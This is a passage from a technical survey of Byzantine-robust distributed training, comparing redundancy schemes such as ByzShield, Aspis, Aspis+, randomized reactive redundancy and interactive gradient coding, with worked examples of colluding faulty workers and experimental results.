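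With five copies of each file, the attacker needs three workers to distort a file. Since two workers share at most one file, two distorted files can have only one faulty worker in common. Distorting both therefore takes at least 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 workers. Three or four faulty workers can distort one file, and five can distort two. The eigenvalue bound is much looser here. For five faulty workers it is 5.56 files, nearly three times the true maximum of two, although Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy describe it as very accurate.

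### Experiments on small photographs

Like DETOX, ByzShield follows the votes with a robust rule. The server takes the coordinate-wise median of the gradients that win the votes.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tested the system on Amazon's cloud by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as in the DETOX experiments. They ran most of the tests on the 25-worker cluster with five copies and a smaller set on the 15-worker cluster, where they saw similar effects. For each method, they picked the faulty workers that could do the most damage. On the larger cluster, these workers could distort the following shares of the gradients:

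| Faulty workers | ByzShield | Groups of five (DETOX) | No redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 36% | 60% | 36% |

In Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy's experiments, the faulty workers used the ALIE attack, sent a constant vector, or sent a reversed gradient. Under ALIE, ByzShield had an average accuracy advantage of at least 20% over median-based methods, with both three and five faulty workers. It also did much better than Bulyan and than Multi-Krum with or without DETOX. Against constant vectors, ByzShield's advantage over majority votes on gradient signs was about 20% with three faulty workers and smaller with five.

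The reversed gradient was a weaker attack, and all the methods handled it well when few workers were faulty. With nine faulty workers, DETOX combined with a median stayed at 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. ByzShield still reached a fairly high accuracy, but Multi-Krum without redundancy did better. With that many faulty workers, ByzShield had as many wrong gradients as a cluster without copies, so its extra computation no longer reduced errors.

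The plain median also beat DETOX under this attack when three workers were faulty. Without redundancy, 12% of the gradients used by the median were wrong, whereas the same three workers corrupted 20% of the group results in DETOX. This comparison shows that using groups is risky when an attacker can learn the assignment, but it doesn't show how the methods would compare under random hardware faults. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy left weaker, random attacks to future work.

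Some combinations were impossible because the robust rules need a minimum number of gradients. If c of the gradients may be wrong, Multi-Krum needs at least 2c + 3 and Bulyan at least 4c + 3. DETOX's five groups produce only five gradients, which is just enough for Multi-Krum to handle one wrong gradient, but Bulyan would need seven. ByzShield gives the robust rule 25 accepted gradients from the same number of workers.

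The price was a much longer running time. Under ALIE with three faulty workers, the full training took:

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| Median, no redundancy | 3.14 |
| DETOX with a median of averages | 4.00 |
| ByzShield | 10.81 |

ByzShield takes longer than DETOX, but not because of the number of copies, since workers in both process the same number of images. A DETOX worker sends one gradient for all its data, whereas a ByzShield worker computes and sends five, one for each file. The server then counts 25 votes instead of five. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy thought that graphics processors, which their software did not yet support, and further work on communication could reduce the extra time.

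### Larger clusters and unnamed culprits

The amount of communication grows with the cluster. In the Latin-square assignment with three copies, each of the K workers has a load of K/3 files. In a cluster of 303 workers, every worker would therefore send 101 gradients per round, each as long as the model's list of parameters. The server would also have to split each batch into 101² = 10,201 files, so the batch would need at least that many examples. Each worker would still process the same amount of data as in groups of three.

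The construction also works only for certain cluster sizes. The Latin-square formulas require K = rl, where l is a power of a prime, and the 25-worker design requires K to be the square of a prime. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy argue that these conditions leave plenty of choice on a cloud service, where an operator can rent as many machines as the design needs.

Finding the exact worst case becomes impractical long before the cluster reaches such a size. There are 6,435 ways to choose seven faulty workers out of 15, about two million ways to choose nine out of 25, and more than 900 billion ways to choose nine out of 93. An operator of a larger cluster would have to rely on a bound from the eigenvalue or from counting pairs.

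Like DETOX, ByzShield filters out wrong gradients without detecting the workers that sent them, a distinction that Konstantinidis and colleagues later drew. Excluding the workers that lose votes would not help here either, because in the attack by a0, b0 and c1, the losers are c0, b3 and a4, which are all honest. ByzShield votes on each file separately and never combines disagreements across files, even though every worker in this assignment shares a file with each of ten others.

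## Finding the culprits from who agrees with whom (2021 to 2023)

*Aspis* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) combines the evidence from different files. Every pair of workers shares files, and the server examines all the agreements and disagreements together before it accepts any gradient. In 2022, Konstantinidis and colleagues added a second version, Aspis+, which needs far fewer files.

A similar idea appeared earlier in grid computing, where an organiser splits a long calculation among many participants. In *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009), the participants test each other, first in pairs and then along a graph in which each participant has eight connections. If at most 10% of them are bad, five rounds are enough to find every false reply.

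### A file for every set of workers

Aspis has one file for every possible set of r workers, so the number of files is f = C(K, r), the number of ways to choose r workers out of K. With seven workers and three copies of each file, there are 35 files, from {1, 2, 3} to {5, 6, 7}. The earlier pattern that led to two sets of suspects used only seven of these 35 sets.

Each worker holds C(K − 1, r − 1) files, which is 15 here. Any two workers share C(K − 2, r − 2) files, which is 5 here, because the other r − 2 holders of each shared file can be any of the remaining K − 2 workers.

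All workers have the same position in this pattern, so knowing the assignment doesn't help an attacker decide which ones to take over. In a cluster of 15, any three workers hold the majority on 37 of the 455 files, or 8%. With Latin squares, an attacker who picked the right three could distort 12% of the files.

### The agreement graph

After each round, the server draws a graph with one point for each worker. It joins two workers with a line if they returned the same gradient for every file they share.

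Honest workers always agree with each other, so a line connects every two of them. In graph theory, such a set of points is a clique. This clique has at least K − q members, and a faulty worker that returns only correct gradients can belong to it too.

An honest worker can disagree only with faulty workers, and there are at most q of them. Any worker that disagrees with more than q others must therefore be faulty, and the server can exclude it at once. The server then looks for the largest clique in the graph:

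- If one clique is larger than all the others, the server trusts its members and treats every other worker as faulty. For each file, it uses the gradient from a trusted holder, or leaves the file out if there is none. It then averages these gradients.
- If two or more cliques tie for the largest, detection has failed. The server takes a majority vote on each file and then the coordinate-wise median of the winning gradients, as in ByzShield.

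The graph depends on which gradients the server counts as equal. Konstantinidis and colleagues found that honest workers' results matched exactly on ordinary processors. On graphics processors, the same calculation gave slightly different results, with errors below 10⁻⁶, so the server treats two gradients as equal if the length of their difference is at most 10⁻⁵ times the length of the longer one. Under the ALIE attack, the differences were at least 100,000 times this tolerance.

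### Seven workers, three of them faulty

In an example with seven workers and three copies of each file, workers 1, 2 and 3 are faulty. In the first case, they act independently and return wrong gradients for all their files. Each disagrees with all four honest workers, which is more than q = 3, so the server identifies all three faulty workers. The largest clique is {4, 5, 6, 7}. The server has a correct gradient for 34 of the 35 files and leaves out only file {1, 2, 3}, which no honest worker holds.

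The three faulty workers are also caught if they send identical wrong gradients on every file, because they then form a separate clique with only three members. A majority vote would accept 13 wrong gradients in this case, since the faulty workers hold at least two copies of each of 13 files.

To avoid detection, they have to limit the number of honest workers they disagree with. Suppose they pick workers 4, 5 and 6 as their victims and always agree with worker 7. They send identical wrong gradients only when they have the majority and no copy belongs to worker 7:

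| Holders of the file | Number of files | Gradients from faulty workers | Result of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Two of workers 1 to 3 and one of 4 to 6 | 9 | Wrong | Wrong |
| One of workers 1 to 3 and two of 4 to 6 | 9 | Correct | Correct |
| Workers 4, 5 and 6 | 1 | None | Correct |
| Worker 7 and any two others | 15 | Correct | Correct |

Workers 1 to 6 now disagree with only three others each. The graph has two cliques of four, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and the server cannot tell which one is honest, just as two sets of suspects could fit the same results in the earlier example. It falls back on voting and accepts ten wrong gradients out of 35, which then go into the median.

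### The most damage in a vote

The same attack works for any odd r. The q faulty workers choose q honest victims and distort the files whose holders all belong to these two groups. There are C(2q, r) such files. Since r is odd, one group has the majority on each of them, and by symmetry each group has the majority on half. The attacker therefore distorts

½ · C(2q, r) files,

which for q = 3 and r = 3 is half of 20.

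Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy proved that no attack can win the vote on more files. To distort a file with j faulty holders, all j must disagree with each of its r − j honest holders. Each faulty worker can disagree with at most q others without being exposed. There are C(q, j) ways to choose the faulty holders, and for each choice at most C(q, r − j) ways to choose the honest ones. With three copies, j is 2 or 3, so the attacker can distort at most

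C(q, 2) · q + C(q, 3)

files. For q = 3 this is 9 + 1 = 10, and in general the sum equals ½ · C(2q, r).

The agreement graph reduces the damage even when it fails to identify anyone. When three of 15 workers are faulty, the attacker has the majority on 37 files but can use it on only ten if he wants to stay hidden.

### Four assignments side by side

Konstantinidis and colleagues compared the damage from the worst choice of faulty workers in a cluster of 15 with three copies. In the table below, the column for votes alone counts all the files on which the faulty workers have the majority, and so shows how Aspis's assignment would perform without the agreement graph:

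| Faulty workers | No redundancy | Groups of three | Latin squares | All subsets, votes alone | All subsets, with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3% | 20% | 4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 20% | 12% | 8.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 40% | 20% | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 40% | 32% | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 40.0% | 60% | 48% | 34.1% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 60% | 56% | 44.6% | 40.0% |

With few faulty workers, most of the improvement over Latin squares comes from the graph. With seven faulty workers, the attacker can have seven victims among the eight honest workers, so the graph hardly restricts the choice.

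In a large cluster where a share p of the workers is faulty, the attack distorts about ½ · (2p)^r of the files. With three copies (r = 3), this is 4p³, or 0.4% when a tenth of the workers are faulty, compared with a limit of 3% for Latin squares. Without copies, the distorted share would be p, which is higher whenever fewer than half of the workers are faulty.

### A clique that is larger than the honest one

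The theorem's proof assumes that the server votes. But the published rule lets the server skip the vote when one clique is larger than all the others, and an attacker can exploit this by choosing fewer victims.

In the seven-worker example, suppose the faulty workers 1, 2 and 3 disagree only with workers 4 and 5. They then form a clique of five with workers 6 and 7, while the honest workers 4, 5, 6 and 7 form a clique of only four. The server keeps the larger clique and excludes workers 4 and 5, although both are honest. It now accepts a wrong gradient even when only one of a file's three copies is held by a faulty worker, if workers 4 and 5 hold the other two, because it discards their results. The attacker again distorts ten files, but this time the server averages the gradients without taking a median.

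In larger clusters, this attack can exceed the theorem's limit. With four faulty workers out of 15, the attacker chooses three victims. Together, these seven workers hold every copy of 35 files, and the faulty workers hold at least one copy of 34 of them. The attacker can therefore distort 34 files instead of the 28 that the theorem allows. With seven faulty workers and six victims, he can distort 266 files instead of 182.

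To close the gap, the server should trust a clique only if every other clique with at least K − q members is a subset of it, because any clique that large could contain all the honest workers. In the example, {4, 5, 6, 7} has the required four members, so the server would vote. The theorem's limit then applies.

### The time it takes to find cliques

Finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-complete, so no one knows a method that is fast for every large graph. The algorithm in Aspis lists all maximal cliques, those that no further worker can join, and its running time can grow in proportion to 3^(K/3). But Konstantinidis and colleagues found it fast in practice, taking at most 15 milliseconds for 100 workers with five copies. Their supplement lists times of 40 to 55 milliseconds for 100 workers with three copies, and about 1 or 2 milliseconds for 50 workers with five.

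Building the graph took far longer, about 4 seconds for 100 workers with three copies and 14 to 16 seconds for 50 workers with five. In the second case, each of the 1,225 pairs of workers shares 17,296 files, so there are about 21 million comparisons per round.

These measurements cover only the two attacks, in which the graph has a simple structure. An attacker could slow down the server by creating many more cliques. With 40 of 100 workers, he could stage 20 separate disputes, each between two of his workers and a different honest worker over the file all three share. Each dispute doubles the number of maximal cliques, so 20 disputes would produce about a million. The server could search only for the cliques it needs instead of listing them all, but that search can also be slow in the worst case.

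### The cost of 455 files

The large number of files is a bigger obstacle. With 15 workers and three copies, the server has to split each batch into 455 files, so the batch size must be a multiple of 455. Each worker computes 91 gradients and sends all of them to the server, compared with five in the Latin-square assignment and one in a group. With 100 workers, there are 161,700 files and each worker computes 4,851 gradients. With five copies, as in the fastest clique test, a batch would need more than 75 million examples.

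Large batches can slow learning and make the model less accurate on new data, because the model gets fewer updates from the same number of examples. Konstantinidis and colleagues tested the ALIE attack with 15 workers, giving Aspis batches of 14,560 images (32 per file) and the other methods batches of 480. All the methods trained for 16 passes over the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, which allowed about 1,670 updates with the small batches but only 55 with the large ones.

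Aspis took up to five times as long as other methods to complete the same number of passes. The researchers ran most of the training on a single machine that simulated the server and the workers, and they did not analyse the running time in detail. They recommend Aspis mainly for large datasets and compact models because the server has to store many gradients at once.

### Experiments with Aspis

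The tests used the same network and photographs as the ByzShield experiments, with 15 or 21 workers and three copies. When two or four of the 15 workers colluded in the ALIE attack, Aspis's accuracy advantage over both the plain median and DETOX averaged at least 35%. Aspis also did much better than Bulyan and Multi-Krum where those rules could run. Results with 21 workers were similar. Konstantinidis and colleagues repeated some tests with a second random seed, which noticeably changed the accuracy of the other methods but hardly affected Aspis.

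The colluding workers used the attack that always produces a tie, so the server did not identify any of them in these tests. Aspis's advantage came from having fewer wrong gradients after the vote. With four faulty workers, 6% of the gradients were wrong under Aspis, compared with 27% without redundancy and 40% with workers in groups. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the assignment, because the researchers chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each method.

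Against reversed gradients, most methods reached about 80% accuracy, including some without any redundancy. Aspis did worse here than its small share of wrong gradients would suggest, which Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute to the large batches. In a third attack, Fall of Empires, faulty workers send vectors that stay close to the true gradient but push the combined gradient in the opposite direction. Under this attack, Aspis's lead over the median and DETOX grew with the number of faulty workers.

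Independent faults are much easier to handle. With six faulty workers out of 15, the server identifies all of them and loses only the 20 files that no honest worker holds, or 4.4% of the batch. Groups also work against such faults if the faulty workers are well spread out. At best, five faulty workers are all in different groups and lose every vote.

### Fewer files from a block design

To identify faulty workers, the server needs to compare the results of every pair of workers, but each pair can share fewer files than the 13 it shares in Aspis with 15 workers. Aspis+ uses a block design, a collection of equal-sized sets of workers in which every pair appears together the same number of times. The notation 2-(v, k, λ) describes a design with v workers, k workers in each set, and λ sets containing each pair.

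In a 2-(15, 3, 1) design, every two workers share exactly one file. There are 105 pairs of workers and each file covers three pairs, so 35 files are enough. Each worker holds seven files. The Latin-square assignment for 15 workers has only 25 files, but each worker shares no file with four of the others.

Konstantinidis and colleagues used this design with batches of 770 images, about one nineteenth the size of their Aspis batches. For 25 workers, they used a 2-(25, 3, 1) design with 100 files and batches of 1,800 images.

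One round now provides much less evidence. If the same two faulty workers always share their file with the same honest worker, they disagree with only that worker, however long training continues. Aspis+ therefore changes the assignment in every round by shuffling the workers among the positions in the design. It also keeps the same agreement graph for a number of rounds, called the detection window:

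1. At the start of a window, the server draws a line between every two workers.
2. After each round, it removes the line between any two workers that disagreed.
3. It marks a worker as faulty when the worker has disagreed with more than q others since the window began.
4. It ignores the marked workers until the window ends. A file with only marked holders drops out, and a file with some marked holders gets its gradient from the others. The server takes votes and a median for the remaining files.

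Counting each worker's disagreements replaces the search for cliques.

### Why reshuffling exposes a fixed set

For example, suppose workers 1 and 2 in the seven-worker design are faulty and falsify the one file they share in each round. When q = 2, the server identifies a worker as faulty once it has disagreed with more than two others. In the first round, workers 1 and 2 share their file with worker 3, so both disagree with worker 3 and lose their lines to it. In the second round they share a file with worker 7, which brings each to two disagreements. In the third round they share a file with worker 5, and the server identifies both as faulty.

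Catching them takes at least three rounds, because they disagree with at most one new worker per round. It takes longer if they share a file with the same honest worker twice. The third holder of their shared file is equally likely to be any of the five honest workers, so the chance of meeting three different ones in three rounds is 4/5 × 3/5, or 48%. On average, catching them takes 3.9 rounds.

In a cluster of 15, two faulty workers could share a file with any of 13 honest workers, and repeats are rarer. The chance of exposing them within five rounds is over 99%. With more than two faulty workers, each one can have several faulty partners on different files, and so have several disagreements in a single round.

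These calculations assume that the two workers falsify their shared file in every round. A patient attacker can instead choose two victims at the start of the window and falsify the file only when one of them holds the third copy. The server will then never identify his workers. But a victim holds the third copy in only 2 of 13 rounds on average, and the attacker distorts only one file out of 35 in those rounds. Over many rounds, he distorts an average of 0.4% of the files, the same as the limit for Aspis in the table. The two figures match because a random shuffle uses 35 of the 455 possible sets of three workers, and each set is equally likely to occur.

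Starting a new window erases the evidence, which helps the attacker a little. He can falsify files freely in the first rounds of each window until he has used up his two victims. This lets him distort about four files in a window of 15 rounds, compared with 2.3 if he uses only victims chosen in advance.

Aspis+ offers less protection in a single round. With four faulty workers, six pairs share a file, so an attacker could distort up to 6 of the 35 files, or 17%, before the evidence builds up. Konstantinidis and colleagues did not look for the best attack on Aspis+, which they designed for random faults.

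### When the faulty workers change

Evidence from different rounds can be combined in this way only if the same workers remain faulty. Suppose workers 1 and 2 are faulty in the first round and falsify the file they share with worker 5. In the second round, they behave correctly, and workers 3 and 4 falsify the file they share with worker 5. No more than two workers are faulty at any time, but worker 5 has now disagreed with four others. The server marks worker 5, which was honest throughout, but none of the four workers that sent wrong gradients.

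Aspis avoids this problem because it starts a new graph in every round. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore recommend Aspis against attackers who can switch between workers, and Aspis+ against hardware or software faults that last for a while.

In tests of Aspis+, the researchers picked a new random set of faulty workers every 50 rounds. They did not tell the server when these changes would happen, and it used windows of 15 rounds, so some changes fell in the middle of a window. After such a change, the server may mark more than q workers. It then treats only the q most recently marked workers as faulty and starts using the others again.

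*SERENE* (2024), which looks for colluding workers in edge computing by replicating tasks, also assumes a fixed list of workers. That assumption fails in a network of vehicles, for example, where machines come and go and the graph would have to change with them.

### Detection within five rounds

Konstantinidis and colleagues tested Aspis+ with two and four faulty workers out of 15, and with seven and nine out of 25. The faulty workers sent wrong gradients only for files on which they had the majority. The server identified all of them within five rounds in every experiment.

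Under the ALIE attack on 15 workers, Aspis+ had an accuracy advantage of at least 15% over the competing methods. Under the constant-vector attack on 25 workers, its advantage over methods that vote on gradient signs was at least 20% with seven faulty workers and larger with nine.

### Conditions for convergence

Konstantinidis and colleagues also proved that training with Aspis approaches the best possible model under certain conditions. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution, and unusually large gradients must be rare. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. The server must use the whole dataset in every step and combine the gradients with a geometric median. Fewer than half of the files can be distorted, and each file must contain enough examples relative to the number of parameters.

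If the model has d parameters and the dataset has n examples, the theorem states that, with high probability, the distance from the best parameters after t steps is at most

aᵗ · (distance at the start) + c · √(df/n),

where a is a number below 1 that depends on the shape of the loss, and c is a constant. The first term shrinks to zero as training continues, but the second does not. It also increases with the number of files, because smaller files give noisier gradients.

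The researchers tested the method on a linear regression problem with 50,000 examples, 100 parameters and 15 workers. Here √(df/n) is 0.95 with Aspis's 455 files and 0.1 with five groups, so the theorem gives a weaker guarantee for Aspis even though fewer of its files are distorted. In practice the errors were tiny. The labels were computed from the true parameters without noise, so the correct gradients of all the files led to the same solution.

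Aspis converged within 30 steps against six colluding workers that sent reversed gradients, while DETOX failed in all 100 runs. A geometric median without redundancy also converged, but much more slowly. Against constant vectors, the median converged faster than Aspis. In a separate comparison with random faulty workers, Aspis+ converged faster than Aspis but reached a higher final error.

None of these guarantees covers the neural networks in the experiments, because their loss is not convex. The limit on the number of distorted files holds for any loss, but it does not determine how accurate the trained network will be.

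### No larger tests so far

The largest cluster in these experiments had 25 workers, and Aspis and Aspis+ do not appear to have been tested on a larger one since. The main experiments in *SENTINEL* (2026), a more recent detection method, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. But SENTINEL assumes that the malicious workers do not collude, and its tests relaxed this assumption only partly, by having a quarter of them attack at the same time.

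With three copies of each file, Aspis would need 333,375 files for a cluster of 127 workers. A block design would reduce this to 2,667, but each worker would still have to send 63 gradients per round, or about 38 billion numbers for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

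## Settling disputes with extra computation (2019 to 2026)

Aspis examines only the results that workers have already returned, and uses a vote when two explanations fit those results equally well. When results disagree, a server can instead have other workers recompute the disputed gradient, or compute it itself. DRACO's lower bound of 2q + 1 copies doesn't apply to a server that does this.

### Extra copies after a disagreement

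In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, Gupta and Vaidya have other workers do the extra computation, which they call reactive redundancy. Each round has four steps:

1. The server gives every example in the batch to q + 1 workers.
2. It compares the q + 1 gradients for each example and accepts them if they all agree.
3. If they differ, the server sends that example to q more workers. It then has 2q + 1 gradients, and the majority is correct. Any worker that returned something else is faulty.
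4. The server removes the faulty workers from the cluster and lowers q by the number it has removed.

For q = 5, the server normally needs six copies of each gradient, compared with 11 in DRACO. It needs 11 only for disputed examples. Every round with a dispute exposes at least one faulty worker, so a training run can have no more than five such rounds. Once the server has removed three faulty workers, q falls to 2 and three copies are enough.

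The limit of five rounds holds only if the same workers are faulty throughout, as Gupta and Vaidya assume. An attacker who can take over new workers after each removal can keep causing disputes. The rule also permanently removes a machine that makes even one transient error.

Workers don't have to send each gradient separately. Gupta and Vaidya give an example that uses a code similar to the three-worker gradient code described earlier. The code shows that some message is false, but not which worker sent it. After a failed check, the server has each worker also compute the other two workers' messages. The server then has three versions of every message, and a majority vote on each identifies the faulty worker.

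### Checking a random sample of rounds

Computing each gradient six times is wasteful if no worker cheats. A fixed scheme needs at least q + 1 copies in every round, so Gupta and Vaidya's randomized scheme gives up certainty about individual rounds. By default, the server assigns each gradient to only one worker. After the gradients arrive, it checks them with probability c. In a check, q more workers compute each gradient, and the server settles any disputes as before.

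A faulty worker has to send its gradient before anyone knows whether the server will check that round, so it can't send correct gradients only in checked rounds.

The average cost follows from the three possible kinds of round. A round without a check takes one computation per gradient. A check that finds no dispute takes q + 1, and a check in which every gradient is in dispute takes 2q + 1. If nobody cheats, the average number of computations per gradient is

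(1 − c) · 1 + c · (q + 1) = 1 + cq,

and it can never exceed 1 + 2cq. For five faulty workers, this gives:

| Share of rounds checked (c) | Average copies, no disputes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 11 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.1 |

Gupta and Vaidya use a different measure, the expected efficiency, defined as the average over rounds of the number of gradients used divided by the number computed. Its lower bound is 1 − 2qc/(2q + 1), or 91% for q = 5 and c = 10%. Even at 91%, the cluster may do twice the work of an unprotected one, because nine rounds with one copy of each gradient and one round with 11 copies add up to 20 copies instead of 10. In practice the amount of computation stays near the middle column, because disputes stop once the server has removed the faulty workers.

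### What passes between checks

A worker that sends a wrong gradient in every round can't survive a single check. Suppose instead that it cheats in each round with probability a, independently of earlier rounds. It escapes one check with probability 1 − a and n checks with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The server catches it in any given round only if it cheats and the server checks, which has probability ca. The chance that it is still in the cluster after t rounds is therefore

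(1 − ca)ᵗ.

If the server checks 2% of rounds, a worker that always cheats has a 13% chance of going uncaught for 100 rounds. A worker that cheats in a tenth of rounds has about the same chance of going uncaught for 1,000. If training continues long enough, the server catches every worker that keeps cheating.

A worker that cheats less often takes longer to catch but does no more damage on average. Each wrong gradient has a 2% chance of falling in a checked round, so an average of (1 − c)/c = 49 get through before one is caught, whatever the value of a. Five colluding workers spoil about 49 updates if they all cheat in the same rounds, because one check exposes them all, but about 245 if each waits to cheat until the server has removed the previous one.

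Gupta and Vaidya give the chance of a faulty update in any one round as (1 − (1 − a)^q)(1 − c) when workers act independently. With q = 5, a = 10% and c = 2%, the chance is 40% per round until the server finds the first culprit. A single wrong gradient can shift a plain average by any amount, so the harm from one such update has no fixed limit.

They argue that the training method converges from any starting point, so a bad update only gives it a new starting point, and a worker that stops cheating does no lasting harm. This argument works well when the loss has a single minimum and training can continue as long as needed. But a neural network may settle in a different minimum after a bad update, and real training runs have a last round. A worker that cheats only in that round has a 98% chance of escaping detection, and no later round can repair the model.

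Their adaptive version makes this weakness worse. It chooses c in each round by weighing efficiency against the chance of a faulty update, and it gives more weight to safety when the loss is high. For q = 5 and a = 10%, the formula calls for checks in about 65% of rounds when the loss is 2.3, the value for random guessing among ten classes. At a loss of 0.1, near the end of a successful run, the rate falls to about 2%. The formula also requires an estimate of how often faulty workers cheat, and those workers can change how often they do so. An operator could avoid the problem at the end of training by checking all of the last rounds.

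Gupta and Vaidya suggest several further changes, though they report no experiments. The server could check outliers more often, or keep a reliability score for each worker and check those with low scores more often. It could apply a robust rule to unchecked gradients to limit the harm from each one. It could also check workers by computing some of the gradients itself. Operators of open training networks also use this kind of spot check.

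### Narrowing a dispute to one example

When the server computes a gradient itself, it needs no further copies of that gradient, because its own result is trusted. Its computing time is limited, however, so it should compute a gradient only when the result would settle a dispute. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds these gradients by querying the workers. The method uses a group assignment with r = q + u copies, where u is between 1 and q, so every group has at least u honest workers. As in DRACO, each worker sends one sum of gradients.

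Take a group of three workers, two of them faulty, so that q = 2 and u = 1. They share eight examples whose gradients are the numbers 1 to 8, and the correct sum is 36. Worker 1 sends 46, worker 2 sends 30 and worker 3 sends 36. A vote is useless here because all three sums differ. The server picks two workers that disagree, say 1 and 3, and asks them about smaller and smaller parts of the sum:

| Examples | Worker 1 | Worker 3 | Where the dispute must be |
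|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 46 | 36 | Somewhere in 1 to 8 |
| 1 to 4 | 10 | 10 | In 5 to 8, where the claims are now 36 and 26 |
| 5 and 6 | 21 | 11 | In 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | In 6, where the claims are now 16 and 6 |

The server computes the gradient of example 6, gets 6, and removes worker 1. It then does the same with workers 2 and 3. After at most two recomputations, every remaining worker agrees with worker 3.

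Worker 1 can't avoid detection by answering the later questions truthfully. Its claim of 46 is off by 10, so if it answers correctly for some examples, its answers for the rest must be off by 10 in total. If it had given the correct answer, 11, for examples 5 and 6, it would have had to claim 25 for examples 7 and 8 instead of 15. The server also makes progress if it happens to pick two faulty workers, because two different claims about one gradient can't both be right.

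In general, each of these contests identifies at least one faulty worker and never mislabels an honest one. So with q + 1 copies, the server recovers the exact sum after computing at most q gradients, each for a single example.

### Few bits but many exchanges

*Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in full and keeps the messages very short. If two workers' sums differ, they differ in at least one entry, so the server can ask about that entry alone. One worker sends its value, and the other replies with a single bit to accept or reject it. After this exchange, either the sender has claimed a wrong value or the other worker has rejected a correct one.

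In the paper's main illustration, a group has ten faulty workers, 10,000 examples and gradients of a million 16-bit entries. Each worker's gradient sum is 2 megabytes. DRACO needs 21 workers in the group, which send 42 megabytes in total. The new method needs 11, which send 22 megabytes, or 48% less. Settling all ten disputes adds at most 2,425 bits, or about 300 bytes. The server computes at most ten gradients, while each worker computes 10,000.

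These extra messages also have a minimum total size. A server that does the fewest possible recomputations has to learn exactly which examples the attacker chose, and identifying ten examples out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits. The method uses about 22 times as many, but both amounts are negligible compared with the size of the gradients.

Waiting is a bigger problem, because narrowing 10,000 examples to one takes 14 steps, and each step needs a message from one worker and then a reply from the other. With a final vote after each contest, ten contests can take 290 exchanges in sequence, while the rest of the cluster is idle. The paper analyses a single round of training. If the server permanently removes the workers it exposes, as in Gupta and Vaidya's scheme, a fixed set of faulty workers can cause this delay only once, but an attacker who can change which workers they control could cause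 it in every round.

The method also depends on exact sums. Hofmeister and colleagues treat gradients as values from a finite set. Real processors round as they add, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on their order. Honest workers would have to add the numbers in the same order, and the server would have to allow for rounding when it subtracts one claimed sum from another.

### Groups with more honest workers

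If each group has at least u honest workers, the server can ignore any sum that fewer than u workers report. Suppose a group has two faulty and two honest workers, so that q = 2 and u = 2. If the faulty workers send different wrong sums, only one worker reports each, and the server exposes both workers without computing anything. If they send the same wrong sum, the group splits two to two, and the server has to compute one gradient, which can expose both.

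For this to work, the server must prevent faulty workers from abandoning each other. It lets one representative of each side answer the questions, and a faulty representative may be the only member of its side to stand by the final claim. Hofmeister and colleagues therefore add a vote. Once the representatives have narrowed the dispute to one example, every worker on both sides must accept or reject the claimed value. If fewer than u workers accept it, they are all faulty, and the same is true if fewer than u reject it. The server computes the gradient only if there are at least u on each side, so every recomputation exposes at least u faulty workers. The total is at most ⌊q/u⌋, which for ten faulty workers gives:

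| Copies (q + u) | Guaranteed honest workers per group (u) | Most recomputations |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 or 15 | 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 16 to 20 | 6 to 10 | 1 |
| 21 | 11 | 0 |

The last row is DRACO. Going from 11 to 12 copies halves the number of recomputations, but that alone rarely justifies the extra copy. In a group with 10,000 examples, it adds 10,000 gradient computations to every round and saves the server at most five.

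Extra copies are more useful when some workers may be slow. With 13 copies, the server can proceed without waiting for two of the group's workers. It then has only one guaranteed honest answer and may need ten recomputations instead of three, but it still gets the exact sum.

### Workers that hold different files

Two workers can compare sums only if they hold the same examples. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction. Its method works with any assignment that has q + u copies of every example. Each worker sends a weighted combination of its gradients, and the server compares the totals it obtains from overlapping sets of workers.

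Their example uses the three-worker code from earlier, with m₁ = ½g₁ + g₂, m₂ = g₂ − g₃ and m₃ = ½g₁ + g₃. Suppose the gradients are 2, 4 and 6, so the correct messages are 5, −2 and 7 and the correct sum is 12. Worker 3 sends 10 instead of 7. The server can calculate the sum from workers 1 and 3 as m₁ + m₃, which gives 15, or from workers 2 and 3 as m₂ + 2m₃, which gives 18. The results differ because the formulas give worker 3's message, and therefore its error, different weights.

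To narrow the dispute, the server asks for the same messages with example 3 left out. Worker 1 sends 5 and worker 2 sends 4. Worker 3 should send 1 but repeats its error and sends 4. The two totals still differ (5 + 4 = 9 and 4 + 2 × 4 = 12), so the disputed example is 1 or 2. The totals for example 2 alone, which worker 3 doesn't hold, are both 4, so it must be example 1. Worker 1's answers imply that the gradient of example 1 is 2, and worker 3's imply that it is 8. The server computes this gradient itself, gets 2, and removes worker 3.

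When each example is stored on r of the K workers, any K − r + 1 workers together hold every example, so the server can calculate the sum from their messages. The server forms q + 1 sets of this size that have all but one member in common. Jain and colleagues proved that if all q + 1 sets give the same sum, it must be correct. They also proved that with q or fewer sets, however they are chosen, the faulty workers could make every set give the same wrong sum.

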